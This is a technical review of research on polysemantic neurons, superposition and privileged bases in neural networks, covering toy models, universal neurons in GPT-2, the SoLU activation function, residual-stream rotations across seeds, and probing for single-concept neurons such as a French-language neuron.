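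Suppose a little more capacity would reduce the loss by five units if it went to feature A and by two if it went to feature B. Moving capacity from B to A then improves the network until their marginal benefits are equal or one of the features reaches a capacity of 0 or 1. At the best allocation, all features with a capacity between 0 and 1 therefore have the same marginal benefit, λ. A feature gets a whole dimension to itself if its marginal benefit is still above λ at a capacity of 1, and it gets no capacity if its marginal benefit is below λ even at 0.

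Whether any features share a dimension depends on how the benefit changes as a feature gets more capacity. With diminishing returns, the first half of a dimension adds more benefit than the second half, so splitting a dimension between two features can be better than giving it all to one. With increasing returns, giving some features whole dimensions and ignoring the rest works better.

To make this exact, Scherlis and colleagues analysed a network of D neurons that square their inputs. It has to compute y = Σ_i v_i x_i², where v_i is the importance of feature i and the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Let k be the kurtosis of a feature's values. For k above 3, the best allocation, with λ now measured on the scale of the importances, is as follows:

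| Importance of the feature | Capacity |
|---|---|
| v_i above λ | a whole dimension |
| v_i between 2λ/(k − 1) and λ | a share of the available dimensions |
| v_i below 2λ/(k − 1) | none |

For k of 3 or less, the D most important features get a whole dimension each and the others get nothing.

Sparsity matters because it raises the kurtosis, k. If a feature is active with probability p and its active values are uniformly distributed around zero, then k = 1.8/p. At p = 0.5, k is 3.6, and only features with an importance between 0.77λ and λ share dimensions. At p = 0.01, k is 180, and the range widens to between about 0.011λ and λ. When p is 0.6 or more, no features share dimensions.

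A feature that is important enough gets a whole dimension to itself, however sparse the features are. If the other features are all equally important, this happens once it is more than (N − 1)/(D − 1) times as important as each of them, where N is the number of features and D is the number of dimensions. With 100 features and 20 dimensions, the threshold is about 5.2.

This result does not hold for every architecture. Scherlis and colleagues also examined the storage model of Elhage and colleagues, with six features in three dimensions, and found that a feature could remain in superposition even when it was orders of magnitude more important than any other.

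Capacity also does not depend on the neuron axes, so orthogonal features keep a capacity of 1 when they are rotated away from the neurons. The squaring network, for example, has no privileged basis even though its nonlinearity is elementwise. It adds up the squares of its neurons with equal weights, so its output is the squared length of Wx plus a constant, which stays the same when W is rotated. Capacity can explain why a feature gets a dimension to itself, but aligning that dimension with a neuron requires the separate pressure from σ described in the previous section.

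When features share dimensions, their grouping limits how much aligning the axes with them can help. In the storage model, features often form small groups, such as opposite pairs, that are orthogonal to all other groups. A suitable choice of axes then gives each neuron only a few features. In the squaring network, all the sharing features form one large group, and every choice of axes produces neurons that mix many of them.

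### Neurons that mix features by accident

Polysemanticity can persist even in a layer wide enough to give each feature its own neuron, so a shortage of dimensions is not its only cause. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) showed this in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, using networks with at least as many neurons as features. Noise or a penalty on activations could keep features on a neuron they happened to share at the start of training, which is the accident of initialization mentioned in the first section.

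Such accidents could be common. In a simplified model where each of 100 features is assigned to one of 200 neurons at random, a given feature has a (199/200)^99, or about 61 per cent, chance of having a neuron to itself. On average, about 39 features would share a neuron, even though many neurons would have no feature.

In their basic setup, no two features are active on the same input. Two features with opposite signs can then share a neuron without increasing the loss, so the loss does not push them apart. If the features were independent and each was active on a tenth of inputs, both would be active on 1 per cent of inputs, and training might well separate them. This accidental sharing should therefore persist most among features that rarely occur together. Shi and colleagues report that Lecomte and colleagues also observed it in trained models beyond the simplified setting. Another possible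 cause, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) attributes to Marshall and Kirchner, is training noise such as dropout, which randomly switches off neurons. Storing features redundantly in several neurons can protect a network against this noise, but it makes those neurons polysemantic.

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, showed that training choices can determine whether a feature gets its own neuron. They used 512 features, with about eight active on each input. A fixed random matrix compressed the features into 64 numbers, and a layer of 1,024 ReLU neurons followed by a linear map had to recover the features from those numbers. They presented the features one at a time and called a neuron monosemantic if more than 99.9 per cent of its total activation came from a single feature.

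Networks trained with higher learning rates had many more monosemantic neurons, yet the losses were indistinguishable. In the network with the highest rate, 503 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron, five had two, and the remaining four had a neuron that was nearly monosemantic. The features' importance and frequency were the same in all the networks, so they cannot explain the difference. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively concluded that the networks had settled into separate minima of the loss, with no path of equal loss between them.

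The monosemantic neurons had clearly negative biases, which the geometry may explain. The dot product of two random directions in 64 dimensions is typically about 0.125 in size. A neuron whose input weights match one feature gets an input of 1 when that feature is active, and perhaps 0.125 when another one is. Without a bias, it responds weakly to about half of all features. A bias of −0.3 removes these weak responses and leaves 0.7 for the matching feature.

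Jermyn and colleagues then started all biases near −1. This left every neuron inactive, so training could not begin. They let the biases decay slowly towards zero until the neurons became active, and switched off the decay for the second half of training. The resulting networks were mostly monosemantic at every learning rate, with about the same loss as before. Around 65 polysemantic neurons remained, close to the number of input dimensions, 64. Together they passed on an approximate linear copy of the input, which the network used to adjust its confidence in the other neurons' outputs.

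The effect of monosemanticity on loss depended on the number of neurons. The networks that started with negative biases had slightly higher losses than the others when there were 256 to 512 neurons for the 512 features, and lower losses when there were more than 512. On a version of the absolute-value task, the more monosemantic networks consistently had lower losses, but a negative starting bias alone did not reliably make a network more monosemantic.

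One of their results seems to contradict Elhage and colleagues. As features became active more often, the neurons became more polysemantic, and almost no monosemantic ones were left when about 128 features were active at once. The results differ because the hidden layer in the models of Elhage and colleagues has direct access to every feature, while here it receives only 64 numbers, from which no method can recover 128 active features exactly. Frequent activity favours dedicated neurons only if the layer can separate the features. An MLP layer in a transformer reads from the residual stream, which probably stores features in superposition too, so its situation may be closer to this experiment than to the absolute-value network.

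### How many features can a layer compute?

The absolute-value network computed more features than its neurons could handle separately. Researchers have since studied how far this can go. Shi and colleagues review a construction by Hänni and colleagues that computes the logical AND of every pair of d yes-or-no features without giving any pair its own neuron. Each neuron adds up a random subset of the features and has a bias of −1, so it becomes active only when at least two members of its subset are present. Averaging all the neurons whose subsets contain both A and B shows whether both are present. Other pairs also activate some of these neurons, but the false signals stay small if few features are present at once.

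Computing features this way still takes more neurons than storing them. Adler and Shavit considered a network architecture whose parameters determine which ordered list of d′ ANDs it computes. They proved that, at constant depth and numerical precision, an architecture that can compute every such list needs a width of at least order √(d′ log d′). Storing the d′ results takes a width of order log d′. For a million results, these widths are about 4,500 and 20, ignoring constant factors and using base-2 logarithms. Even with 4,500 neurons, most of the million results would not have a neuron of their own.

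These proofs show what a network can do with some choice of weights, but training may find a different solution. The experiments of Elhage and colleagues also leave room for doubt. *Compressed Computation* (2025) objects that the hidden layer in those experiments has fewer neurons than there are inputs, so it is hard to distinguish computation in superposition from *compressed computation*. Braun and colleagues had already introduced this distinction, along with a toy model of compressed computation in which a network must compute more ReLUs than it has hidden neurons.

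A dispute over that toy model illustrates the problem. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to output ReLU(x_i) for 100 sparse features. The obvious solution gives 50 features a neuron each and drops the rest. The trained network had a lower loss than this solution, so they concluded that it computed more functions than it had neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) traced the advantage to a flaw in the task. The network had a residual connection and a fixed random embedding, which together added a small linear mixture of the other features to each target. Without this mixture, the advantage disappeared.

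*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) removed the mixture and changed the loss function instead. When the loss squared the errors, the network handled half of the features and dropped the others. When the loss raised them to the fourth power, the network handled all 100. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron handled 10 to 12 features. When the researchers moved one feature's activation pattern onto another feature's neurons, the strongest output switched to the other feature in every pair they tested. This is good evidence that the network used this code.

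The squares of four errors of 0.5 add up to 1, the same as the square of a single error of 1, but their fourth powers add up to only 0.25, compared with 1 for the single error. A loss based on the fourth power therefore penalizes dropping a feature much more heavily than reading many features slightly wrong. In this model, whether features get their own neurons depends on how the loss weighs large errors against small ones, as well as on the number of features, their sparsity and the number of neurons. Language models train on a different loss, the negative log-probability of the correct next token.

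*The Ball and the Box* (2026) adds that a low average error can hide frequent failures. If a layer computes an enormous number of ANDs, the expected fraction it gets wrong can be below 10^−21 even though most inputs produce at least one mistake. Having far fewer neurons than features is also compatible with several mechanisms, so counting dimensions alone does not show that a layer computes in superposition.

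### A prediction for language models

The toy models suggest that an important feature which is active on most tokens should have its own neuron, or a few neurons. If a feature is active on 90 per cent of tokens, it is also active on 90 per cent of the tokens where an independent, rare feature occurs, so sharing a neuron would make the rare feature almost useless. Two independent features that are each active on 1 per cent of tokens would interfere with each other on only 1 per cent of their occurrences.

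A small experiment by Elhage and colleagues supports this reasoning about frequency. They stored five equally important features in two dimensions, each active on 5 per cent of inputs, and the directions formed a regular pentagon. When they made one feature more frequent, the others moved away from it, giving it more room. When they made it less frequent, the others moved closer, and below a certain frequency the network stopped representing it. That model had no privileged basis, however, so the experiment shows how frequency affects the room a feature gets, not whether it gets its own neuron.

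The feature's value also has to vary. A feature that equals 1 on every token needs no neuron, because a bias can supply the constant.

The prediction is only a hypothesis for real language models. Their features are not independent, nobody sets their importance in advance, and chance during training can mix or separate features regardless of their dependence or importance. Calling every rare feature with its own neuron important would also make the prediction impossible to disprove. A fair test needs a separate measure of importance, such as how much the model's loss increases when one removes the feature from the residual stream.

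The natural candidates for dedicated neurons are properties that have a value at every token, such as the token's position in the text or the model's uncertainty about the next token. Neurons that detect a single token are harder to explain, because almost every token in the vocabulary is rare. Elhage and colleagues expected the features in a transformer's first MLP layer to be very sparse and its neurons to be correspondingly polysemantic, and most of the neurons they had seen there were polysemantic.

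## Whether trained models use the neuron directions

Researchers have no list of a language model's features, so they cannot directly check how many features lie along neuron axes. They can instead compare the neuron axes with other directions in the same space. If training did not use the axes, neurons would do no better in these comparisons than the coordinates of a randomly rotated layer.

### Neurons that recur across random seeds

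Two models that differ only in their random seed start from unrelated weights, so a neuron in one has no particular reason to resemble a neuron in the other unless training produces the same feature in both models and aligns it with a single neuron in each. Gurnee and colleagues looked for such pairs in five replications of GPT-2 small and five of GPT-2 medium. They recorded the neurons' activations on 100 million tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text, and computed the correlation between each neuron in one model and every neuron in the other four of the same size.

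With so many candidates, even a meaningless direction will find a fairly good match somewhere. To measure this effect, the researchers multiplied each layer's activations by a random Gaussian matrix, which made every coordinate a random mixture of the layer's neurons, and searched for the best match again. The *excess correlation* of neuron i is

ϱ_i = (1/4) Σ_m (max_j ρ_ij − max_j ρ̄_ij)

where m runs over the other four models, ρ_ij is the correlation with neuron j of model m, and ρ̄_ij is the correlation with the j-th random mixture. For example, if a neuron's best matches average 0.75 among real neurons and 0.2 among mixtures, its excess correlation is 0.55.

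The random matrix is only approximately a rotation, because its rows are not exactly orthogonal. This should hardly affect the baseline, since each row points in a uniformly random direction, as in a random rotation, and the row's length does not affect the correlation.

Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. The 1,253 GPT-2 medium neurons mentioned in the first section met this threshold and make up 1.27 per cent of the model's total. The share was 1.26 per cent in Pythia-160M, a model from another family, and 4.16 per cent in GPT-2 small. One explanation they considered is that larger models have fewer universal neurons. However, Pythia-160M and GPT-2 small have the same number of MLP layers, of the same width, so size cannot explain the difference between those two.

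The matches were consistent across models. For universal neurons in GPT-2 medium, the best correlation was on average only 0.105 higher in the most similar model than in the least similar one. Neurons also tended to have their closest counterparts at a similar depth. Neither pattern would arise by chance, so training uses at least some of the axes.

It is less clear how many features the universal neurons represent. The threshold of 0.5 is arbitrary, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. The method misses a feature that has its own neuron in one model but shares neurons with other features in another model. It can also count the same feature many times. For example, 105 neurons responded to the token that marks the beginning of a text. Few of the apparent duplicates had nearly identical weights. These neurons may compute the same feature with independent errors that partly cancel, or they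 may all respond to one common feature while each also responds to different rare ones. In the second case, some universal neurons would still be polysemantic.

Universal neurons also differ from other neurons within a single model. The input to their GELU is usually negative and occasionally very positive, so its distribution is strongly skewed and has very high kurtosis. For other neurons, the skew is about 0 and the kurtosis about 3, as in a Gaussian. A sum of many small independent contributions is approximately Gaussian, so the typical neuron behaves much like a direction that overlaps slightly with many features.

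Most universal neurons have a large negative bias and are rarely active, like the monosemantic neurons in the toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues. They also tend to have large weights, which training penalized, so these neurons presumably reduce the loss enough to outweigh the penalty.

Their low activation frequency fits poorly with the toy models' prediction that features active on most tokens are the most likely to get their own neurons. In the models that Gurnee and colleagues studied, the most frequently active neurons were mostly in the first quarter of the layers and had low excess correlations. Almost all of them had output weights pointing nearly opposite to their input weights, so each reduced the component of the residual stream that had activated it. Nobody has explained this pattern. The prediction could still hold, because it concerns features, and several neurons can divide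 up a feature that varies on every token, such as position, with each active over only part of its range.

### Rotating a trained layer

Correlations between models cannot show whether a model depends on its own axes. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (Brown, Vyas and Bansal, 2023) tested for this dependence in an image classifier with 92 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Brown and colleagues applied a random rotation to the values entering the first layer's nonlinearity, froze that layer and retrained all the later ones. They then rotated and froze the second layer, retrained the rest, and continued through the network.

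Retraining could not repair the damage from the rotations, although in a linear network the later layers could learn the reverse rotation. The error grew as the rotations reached later layers. As a control, the researchers gave the frozen layers random weights. The error rose by a similar amount, so rotating the layers was about as harmful as not training them. Godfrey and colleagues had already found that rotations do more damage than permutations, but the new control shows how large the damage is.

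This experiment shows that a trained layer is adapted to its axes, but not that individual neurons have meanings, because a layer that spreads every feature over many neurons can also depend on where each neuron's threshold lies.

Brown and colleagues also asked whether networks with different seeds settle on the same axes. They paired each neuron in one network with one in the other, choosing the pairs that maximized the total correlation. The average correlation stayed well below 1 and hardly changed when they made the networks up to 32 times wider. At every width except the narrowest, two untrained networks matched better than two trained ones, perhaps because many untrained neurons respond to the same simple property of the image, such as brightness. A raw correlation between neurons means little without a baseline like the one in the GPT-2 study.

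*Soft Matching Distance* (2023) reports that the coordinate axes of convolutional networks align above chance, including in deep layers and across different architectures and datasets. This is compatible with the poor overall match, because if a few neurons have close counterparts and most have none, the average can be above chance and still far below 1. The GPT-2 results show this pattern, although the image networks may reach their averages differently.

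The early layers seem to partly determine which features get which axes. When Brown and colleagues copied the first two blocks of one network into another and froze them, the neurons in the two networks matched much better. This happened in both a convolutional network and a vision transformer.

### Circuits made of neurons

A model can also use different neuron axes each time. One test is to look for a *circuit*, a small set of components that accounts for a particular behaviour. If the relevant features lie along the axes, a circuit should need few neurons.

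Many researchers have doubted that trained models use the neuron directions, and have instead built circuits from the features of *sparse autoencoders*, networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned dictionary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that earlier comparisons between neurons and these features used the wrong coordinates. Those comparisons used the MLP's output, after the last matrix had mapped the hidden activations back to the width of the residual stream. The coordinates of that output are not neurons as this report uses the term.

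Arora and colleagues compared the options on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Each example was a pair of sentence beginnings, one with a plural subject and one with a singular subject, such as "The parents" and "The parent". The measure m was the difference between the logits of the plural and singular verb forms. They used 300 pairs to choose circuits and 40 others to test them.

To rank the components, they first used *integrated gradients*. For each neuron, this method moves the activation in steps from its value on one sentence to its value on the other, averages the gradient of m along the way, and multiplies the average by the total change in the activation. The neurons with the highest scores form the circuit. The researchers then set everything outside the circuit to its mean activation and computed

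faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

where m(nothing) is the result when every component is at its mean. If the intact model has a logit difference of 4, the circuit alone 3.8 and the fully ablated model 0, the faithfulness is 0.95. They also ablated only the circuit and checked whether the behaviour disappeared.

Circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates of similar quality, but somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features. A different attribution method, RelP, closed this gap. It treats the model as linear around the current input by holding the attention weights, the normalization factor and the nonlinear part of each activation function fixed, and needs only one backward pass. With RelP, about 200 neurons achieved almost perfect scores. The model has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or 458,752 neurons at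 each token position, and Arora and colleagues counted the same neuron at two positions as two components.

They suggest that neurons work better than output coordinates because the neuron basis is privileged. But the hidden layer is also 3.5 times as wide as the residual stream, so the comparison changes both the basis and the width. Extra width alone should not make circuits smaller. For example, if the subject's grammatical number lies along one neuron's axis, a circuit needs only that neuron to represent it. A random rotation of the hidden layer would spread the signal over all 14,336 coordinates, more than the output's 4,096.

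Width may still help indirectly, because a wider layer has room for more features with their own neurons. One could separate the effect of width from that of the neuron axes by rotating the hidden activations, choosing circuits from the rotated coordinates and comparing their size with that of the original circuits. Rotation doesn't change the width, so any increase in circuit size would measure the contribution of the axes. Comparing models with different MLP widths would test the indirect effect of width.

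A small circuit does not require monosemantic neurons either. The paired sentences differ only in grammatical number, so a neuron that responds to plural subjects and to many unrelated things could belong to the circuit without its other responses affecting the test. Arora and colleagues also traced how the model names the capital of a city's state. They found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as getting from the city to the state, and could change the model's answer by altering those neurons' activations. This is stronger evidence that neurons carry usable information, but usually a set of neurons, rather than a single neuron, had a clear role.

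### An activation function that favours the axes

If the nonlinearity gives features a reason to align with neurons, a different nonlinearity might give them a stronger one. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual activation function with

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

where the softmax runs over all the neurons in the layer and the multiplication is coordinate by coordinate. Consider a feature of length 4 in a layer with four neurons. If it lies along one axis, the input is (4, 0, 0, 0), and the output is about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). If it spreads evenly over the neurons, the input is (2, 2, 2, 2), and the output is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has length 1. The function thus preserves aligned features and shrinks spread-out ones.

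Models with SoLU alone performed like ordinary models 30 to 50 per cent smaller. Adding a LayerNorm after SoLU closed this gap in performance, so that SoLU models with up to about 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size.

Three of the researchers then rated neurons without knowing which model they came from. For each neuron, they looked at about 20 passages on which it was strongly active and spent one or two minutes deciding whether a single rule explained at least 80 per cent of its strongest activations. They rated 60 neurons from an ordinary model and 60 from a SoLU model at each of five sizes:

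| Model | Ordinary activation | SoLU with LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers (four sizes) | about 35 per cent interpretable | about 60 per cent |
| 64 layers | 33 per cent | 42 per cent |

The difference in the smaller models is far too large to be due to chance, given 240 neurons of each kind. In the largest model it is five neurons out of 60, which could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest that large models may have more sophisticated neurons that take longer to understand, but they did not test this.

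The LayerNorm makes these results harder to interpret. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but the ordinary activation function scored about halfway between the other two, so the activation function was not responsible for the whole improvement. LayerNorm also enlarges any vector that SoLU has shrunk as a whole. The denominator of the softmax is the same for every neuron, so LayerNorm cancels it:

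LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x))

The model therefore computes the same function as it would if each neuron applied x · exp(x) separately. The competition between neurons affects the activations shown to the raters, which were taken before the LayerNorm, but not what the rest of the model receives.

Spread-out features could pass through in this way as small activations that LayerNorm later enlarges. Elhage and colleagues found some evidence for this in a neuron that responded to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. One of them sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted this description. Weak activations were much more often unrelated to the description after the LayerNorm than before it. The check was informal and covered only one neuron, and the researcher knew whether each example came from before or after the LayerNorm.

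SoLU may therefore have made some features easier to find and others harder. The researchers later lost some confidence in their ratings, because a neuron can look monosemantic when judged only by its strong activations, as in the toy networks. Performance fell without the LayerNorm and recovered once small activations could carry information again, which gave them some circumstantial evidence for superposition.

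### Sparse gates and sparse weights

Another way to encourage specialized neurons is to let only a few contribute to each token. *Mixture-of-experts* models already do this with larger units: each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a gating network chooses a few of them for each token. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, reduced each expert to one input vector and one output vector. The layer adds

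Σ_i g_i (w_in,i · x) w_out,i

to the residual stream, where the gate g_i is zero for all but a few units. Nothing else in the layer is nonlinear, so these units are not neurons in the sense used elsewhere here. Their axes are still privileged, because the gate selects units one at a time.

In models with 1.2 billion parameters, adding an elementwise nonlinearity made predictions worse, raising perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) from 18.2 to between 20.6 and 21.1, depending on the function. The gated layers also compared well with ordinary MLPs and other mixture-of-experts layers trained with the same amount of computation. At least at these scales, strong selection among units need not reduce performance.

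The evidence on interpretability comes from a four-layer model trained on simple children's stories. Schug compared the sets of units that the gate selected for different tokens. The sets were similar among characters' names, among forms of "to be", and between "dog" and other animals. For some tokens, though, the most similar sets belonged to tokens with no recognizable relation to them. Interventions also showed that the layers helped the model recall facts. These results suggest that combinations of units can be interpreted, but they do not show that single units can be.

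Arora and colleagues also mention an approach by Gao and colleagues that trains a model directly to have sparse circuits. One way to do this is to keep most of the weights at zero. This would privilege the coordinates of the residual stream as well as the neurons, because rotating the residual stream preserves the function the model computes but makes most of the zeros in the neighbouring matrices nonzero.

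### The residual stream across seeds

Ordinary training has no such requirement, so the stream's coordinates should not match across seeds, even after renumbering. The preprint *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) tested this on nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m, whose stream has 512 coordinates. McCann ran pairs of models on the same texts and, at each of seven points in the network, calculated the rotation R that best mapped one model's stream onto the other's.

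To check the fit, McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one model and applied it to another. From the output of the third layer onwards, it reconstructed the other model's activations less accurately than a constant would have. After the rotation, it explained between 85 and 99 per cent of their variance. The streams therefore contain similar information in different coordinates.

McCann concludes that R looks like a uniformly random rotation, but two of the tests cannot establish this. The first measures the distance between R and the identity matrix I, given by

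‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr R

where d is the number of coordinates and tr R is the sum of R's diagonal entries. The average distance was 31.99, and a random rotation would have one of about √(2 · 512) = 32. But a permutation that moves nearly every coordinate to a new place also has a trace near zero and therefore the same distance. The second test compares the eigenvalues of R with those of random rotations. These spread evenly around a circle, but so do the eigenvalues of a permutation that moves coordinates around in long cycles.

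A third measurement distinguishes the two cases. The distance between R and the closest permutation was 29.6, whereas it would be zero if the models differed only in the order of their coordinates. A distance of 29.6 corresponds to an average entry of about 0.14 between paired coordinates, where 1 would be a perfect match, and McCann attributes even this to picking the best pairs from a random matrix. Two or three perfectly matched coordinates would change the distance by only about 0.1, so the result applies to the stream as a whole and is weak evidence about whether a few coordinates are exceptions.

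Another of McCann's findings is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. Autoencoders trained separately on the different models learned feature directions that matched closely at intermediate layers. Without rotating either set, the average cosine similarity between best matches was above 0.9. If the models' coordinates were unrelated, the best match among a few thousand directions would typically have a cosine below 0.2. McCann explains this by saying that the directions the autoencoder writes agree while those it reads are rotated. But both kinds lie in the same space as the activations, so this does not resolve the conflict, and the claim needs an independent check.

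Another preprint, *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026), provides a partial one with models of 125 million parameters. Oskin aligned two models with different seeds using the directions that their unembeddings read, then compared the directions that represented concepts in the earlier layers. The two models' concept directions were about 90 degrees apart, like randomly oriented ones, while repeated measurements within one model differed by about 20 degrees.

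The symmetry described earlier doesn't fully explain this difference. It allows a single rotation of the whole stream, so if two models differed only by such a rotation, aligning their unembeddings would align all their layers. Oskin's models also placed concepts differently relative to the output directions. McCann's fits were separate at each point in the network, so they allow for the same kind of difference.

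Oskin also chose the coordinates in advance. Before each training run, he drew a random set of orthogonal axes and added a term to the loss that penalized correlations between the stream's components along those axes in the first six layers. Seven of eight runs succeeded. Correlations between components were much weaker along the chosen axes than along other random ones, even after he removed the five directions with the most variance. Perplexity rose slightly, from 19.1 to 19.5, and accuracy on two language benchmarks stayed within the ordinary models' range.

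The averages include only successful runs, and only five of nine ordinary models trained successfully, so the comparison is less reliable than the small difference in perplexity makes it appear. The models with chosen axes also had other changes, including a fixed rotation halfway through the network. Uncorrelated coordinates also don't have to be meaningful. Any set of activations has some orthogonal axes along which its components are uncorrelated, and the extra loss term aligned those axes with the chosen ones and kept them aligned across six layers.

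## How to tell that a neuron tracks one concept

A neuron that has close counterparts in other models, or belongs to a small circuit, can still respond to several unrelated things. To count as a French neuron, for example, it should be active when the text is French (*sensitivity*) and inactive when it is not (*specificity*). Both should hold for weak activations as well as strong ones, and for text from any source. Changing the neuron's activation should also have an effect that fits the interpretation, such as making French words more or less likely.

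*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) sets similar standards for the features that sparse autoencoders find. A feature's description should make sense on varied text, including examples written to test it, and should agree with the feature's effects on later layers. Many neurons clearly fail these standards. In the paper's small model, which has a single layer of 512 neurons, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

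If a concept is rare, a neuron needs extremely high specificity for most of its activations to be on that concept. Suppose 1 per cent of tokens are French, and a neuron is active on 99 per cent of the French tokens and 1 per cent of the others. In 10,000 tokens, it is active on 99 French tokens and 99 others, so half of its activations are on tokens that aren't French.

Whether a neuron tracks one concept also depends on what counts as one concept. A neuron that is active on every occurrence of "bank" tracks one word but mixes its financial and geographical meanings. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reports that measures of polysemanticity mostly flag such neurons. Of the GPT-2 neurons it identified as detecting a word's form, 67.3 per cent did not distinguish the word's senses, and only 0.1 per cent were selective for one sense. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with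 Scale* (2026) does not treat monosemanticity as a fixed formal property, because the judgement varies with the text, the evaluation method and how finely one divides concepts.

### Strong activations and rare inputs

The simplest way to interpret a neuron is to look at the passages that activate it most strongly. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues did this for BERT, an early language model, using sentences from four sources (*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, 2021). Based on its top examples from Quora, neuron 221 seemed to detect questions about the meaning of songs. Its top examples from Wikipedia began with dates, and those from novels described someone taking an object out of a coat, pocket or briefcase. The neurons in the study showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four sources.

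These "neurons" were coordinates of BERT's final hidden state at a special token that stands for the whole sentence, so this report counts them as part of the residual stream. Random directions produced the same illusion. Two annotators both saw a pattern in the top ten sentences for 20 of 25 coordinates and 27 of 33 random directions, but in only 4 of 29 randomly drawn sets of sentences.

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this mainly by the geometry of the space. Sentences with similar content lie close together, and sentences from each source occupy their own region. So the sentences farthest along any direction tend to resemble one another, but the pattern they share depends on which source they come from. A pattern among the top examples is therefore weak evidence that the direction itself means anything.

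An MLP neuron's strongest activations can also be misleading. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) examined a neuron in the second layer of a Pythia model with 70 million parameters. In 10 billion tokens of training text, 16 of its 20 strongest activations fell on the same fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe". But in a separate sample of 300 million tokens, the neuron responded to many unrelated word combinations, including "prime factors".

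Rare inputs are a problem even for a researcher who looks at every activation. Suppose two neurons both have an activation of 1 on the same 1 per cent of tokens, and each also has an activation of 1 on a further 0.01 per cent that the other does not respond to. Their correlation is still about 0.99, so they look like duplicates despite this difference. Some of the apparent duplicates among the universal neurons may differ in this way.

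### The French neuron

The best-documented positive case comes from the same study by Gurnee and colleagues. They used *probes*, simple classifiers that predict a property of the text from a model's activations. A *k-sparse* probe is a linear classifier that uses at most k neurons, so setting k = 1 finds the single neuron in a layer that best predicts the property.

Finding the best set of k neurons becomes hard as k grows, because a layer of 2,048 neurons contains about 1.4 billion sets of three. The researchers therefore first kept only the neurons whose average activation differed most between text with the property and text without it. For small k, they could then use an optimization algorithm that provably finds the best set among the remaining neurons. For larger k, they trained a series of probes, each time keeping only the neurons with the largest coefficients. They fitted a final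 classifier to the chosen neurons and measured its F1 score on new text. F1 is the harmonic mean of *precision*, the share of the classifier's positive predictions that are correct, and *recall*, the share of true cases it finds.

The study covered seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and 12,288 to 524,288 neurons. It probed for more than 100 yes-or-no features in ten collections. Some were properties of whole documents, such as language, programming language or source. Others were properties of individual tokens, such as part of speech, grammatical role, verb tense, capitalization or position inside a LaTeX formula. The features also included compound words and facts about people, such as occupation and gender.

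"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" looked for language neurons using about 28,000 passages in nine languages from the proceedings of the European Parliament. It averaged each neuron's activation over a passage and trained probes on these averages to separate French passages from the rest. An average cannot distinguish a neuron for French from a neuron for French nouns, so the paper then recorded the best neuron's activation on every token. That neuron was active on tokens in French passages and almost nowhere else.

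Gurnee and colleagues found similar neurons for other contexts. One neuron in the model with 1 billion parameters was active on the word "return" in Go code but not in code from other languages that use it. They suggest that such neurons help the model distinguish uses of a token that occurs in many contexts.

Researchers tested the French neuron's effect by setting its activation to zero on all tokens. In the 70-million-parameter model, this raised the loss on French passages by 8 per cent on average and hardly changed the loss on other languages. The increase on French is good evidence that the model uses the neuron. The result for other languages adds less, because the neuron was already close to zero there and setting it to zero changed almost nothing. A stronger test would be to activate the neuron in English text and check whether French words become more likely.

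In the model with 6.9 billion parameters, ablating one such neuron raised the loss on French by only 0.2 per cent. The small effect does not mean that the neuron is less specific, because the larger model has more than 40 times as many neurons, and others may supply much of the same information.

The evidence establishes that the French neuron's main role is to respond to French, but Gurnee and colleagues do not claim to have proved that the neuron is monosemantic. It also responds to French names and other strings associated with France in text that is not French. These responses could be errors, or the neuron's concept could be somewhat broader than the French language. Rare features are a more serious obstacle to proof. The language dataset contains about 14 million tokens, so a feature that occurs once in ten million tokens would appear in it once or twice, if it occurs in parliamentary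 speech at all.

### Word combinations in the early layers

The neurons for whole contexts were mostly in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues found a different arrangement in the early layers when they probed for 21 compound words, such as "social security". For each compound, they collected 2,000 passages ending with it and 8,000 ending with only one of its two words in the right place, such as "social" followed by a different word.

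Many individual neurons almost perfectly separated a compound such as "social security" from text containing only one of its words. On a wider range of text, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated word combinations, some more strongly than the compound. This had not shown up in probing because the negative examples all contained one of the compound's words. But when the researchers added up the activations of three neurons that all responded to "social security", the sum separated it almost perfectly from every other combination they observed. The three neurons responded to different unrelated combinations, so only "social security" made all of them active together.

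This is a real-model counterpart of the toy networks' shared codes. Word combinations suit such a code because a token can complete only one combination of a given length, so the code never has to represent two of them at the same position. To check that the neuron axes mattered, Gurnee and colleagues also compared the 50 best neurons in a layer with the 50 best of a set of random directions. The neurons predicted the compounds better.

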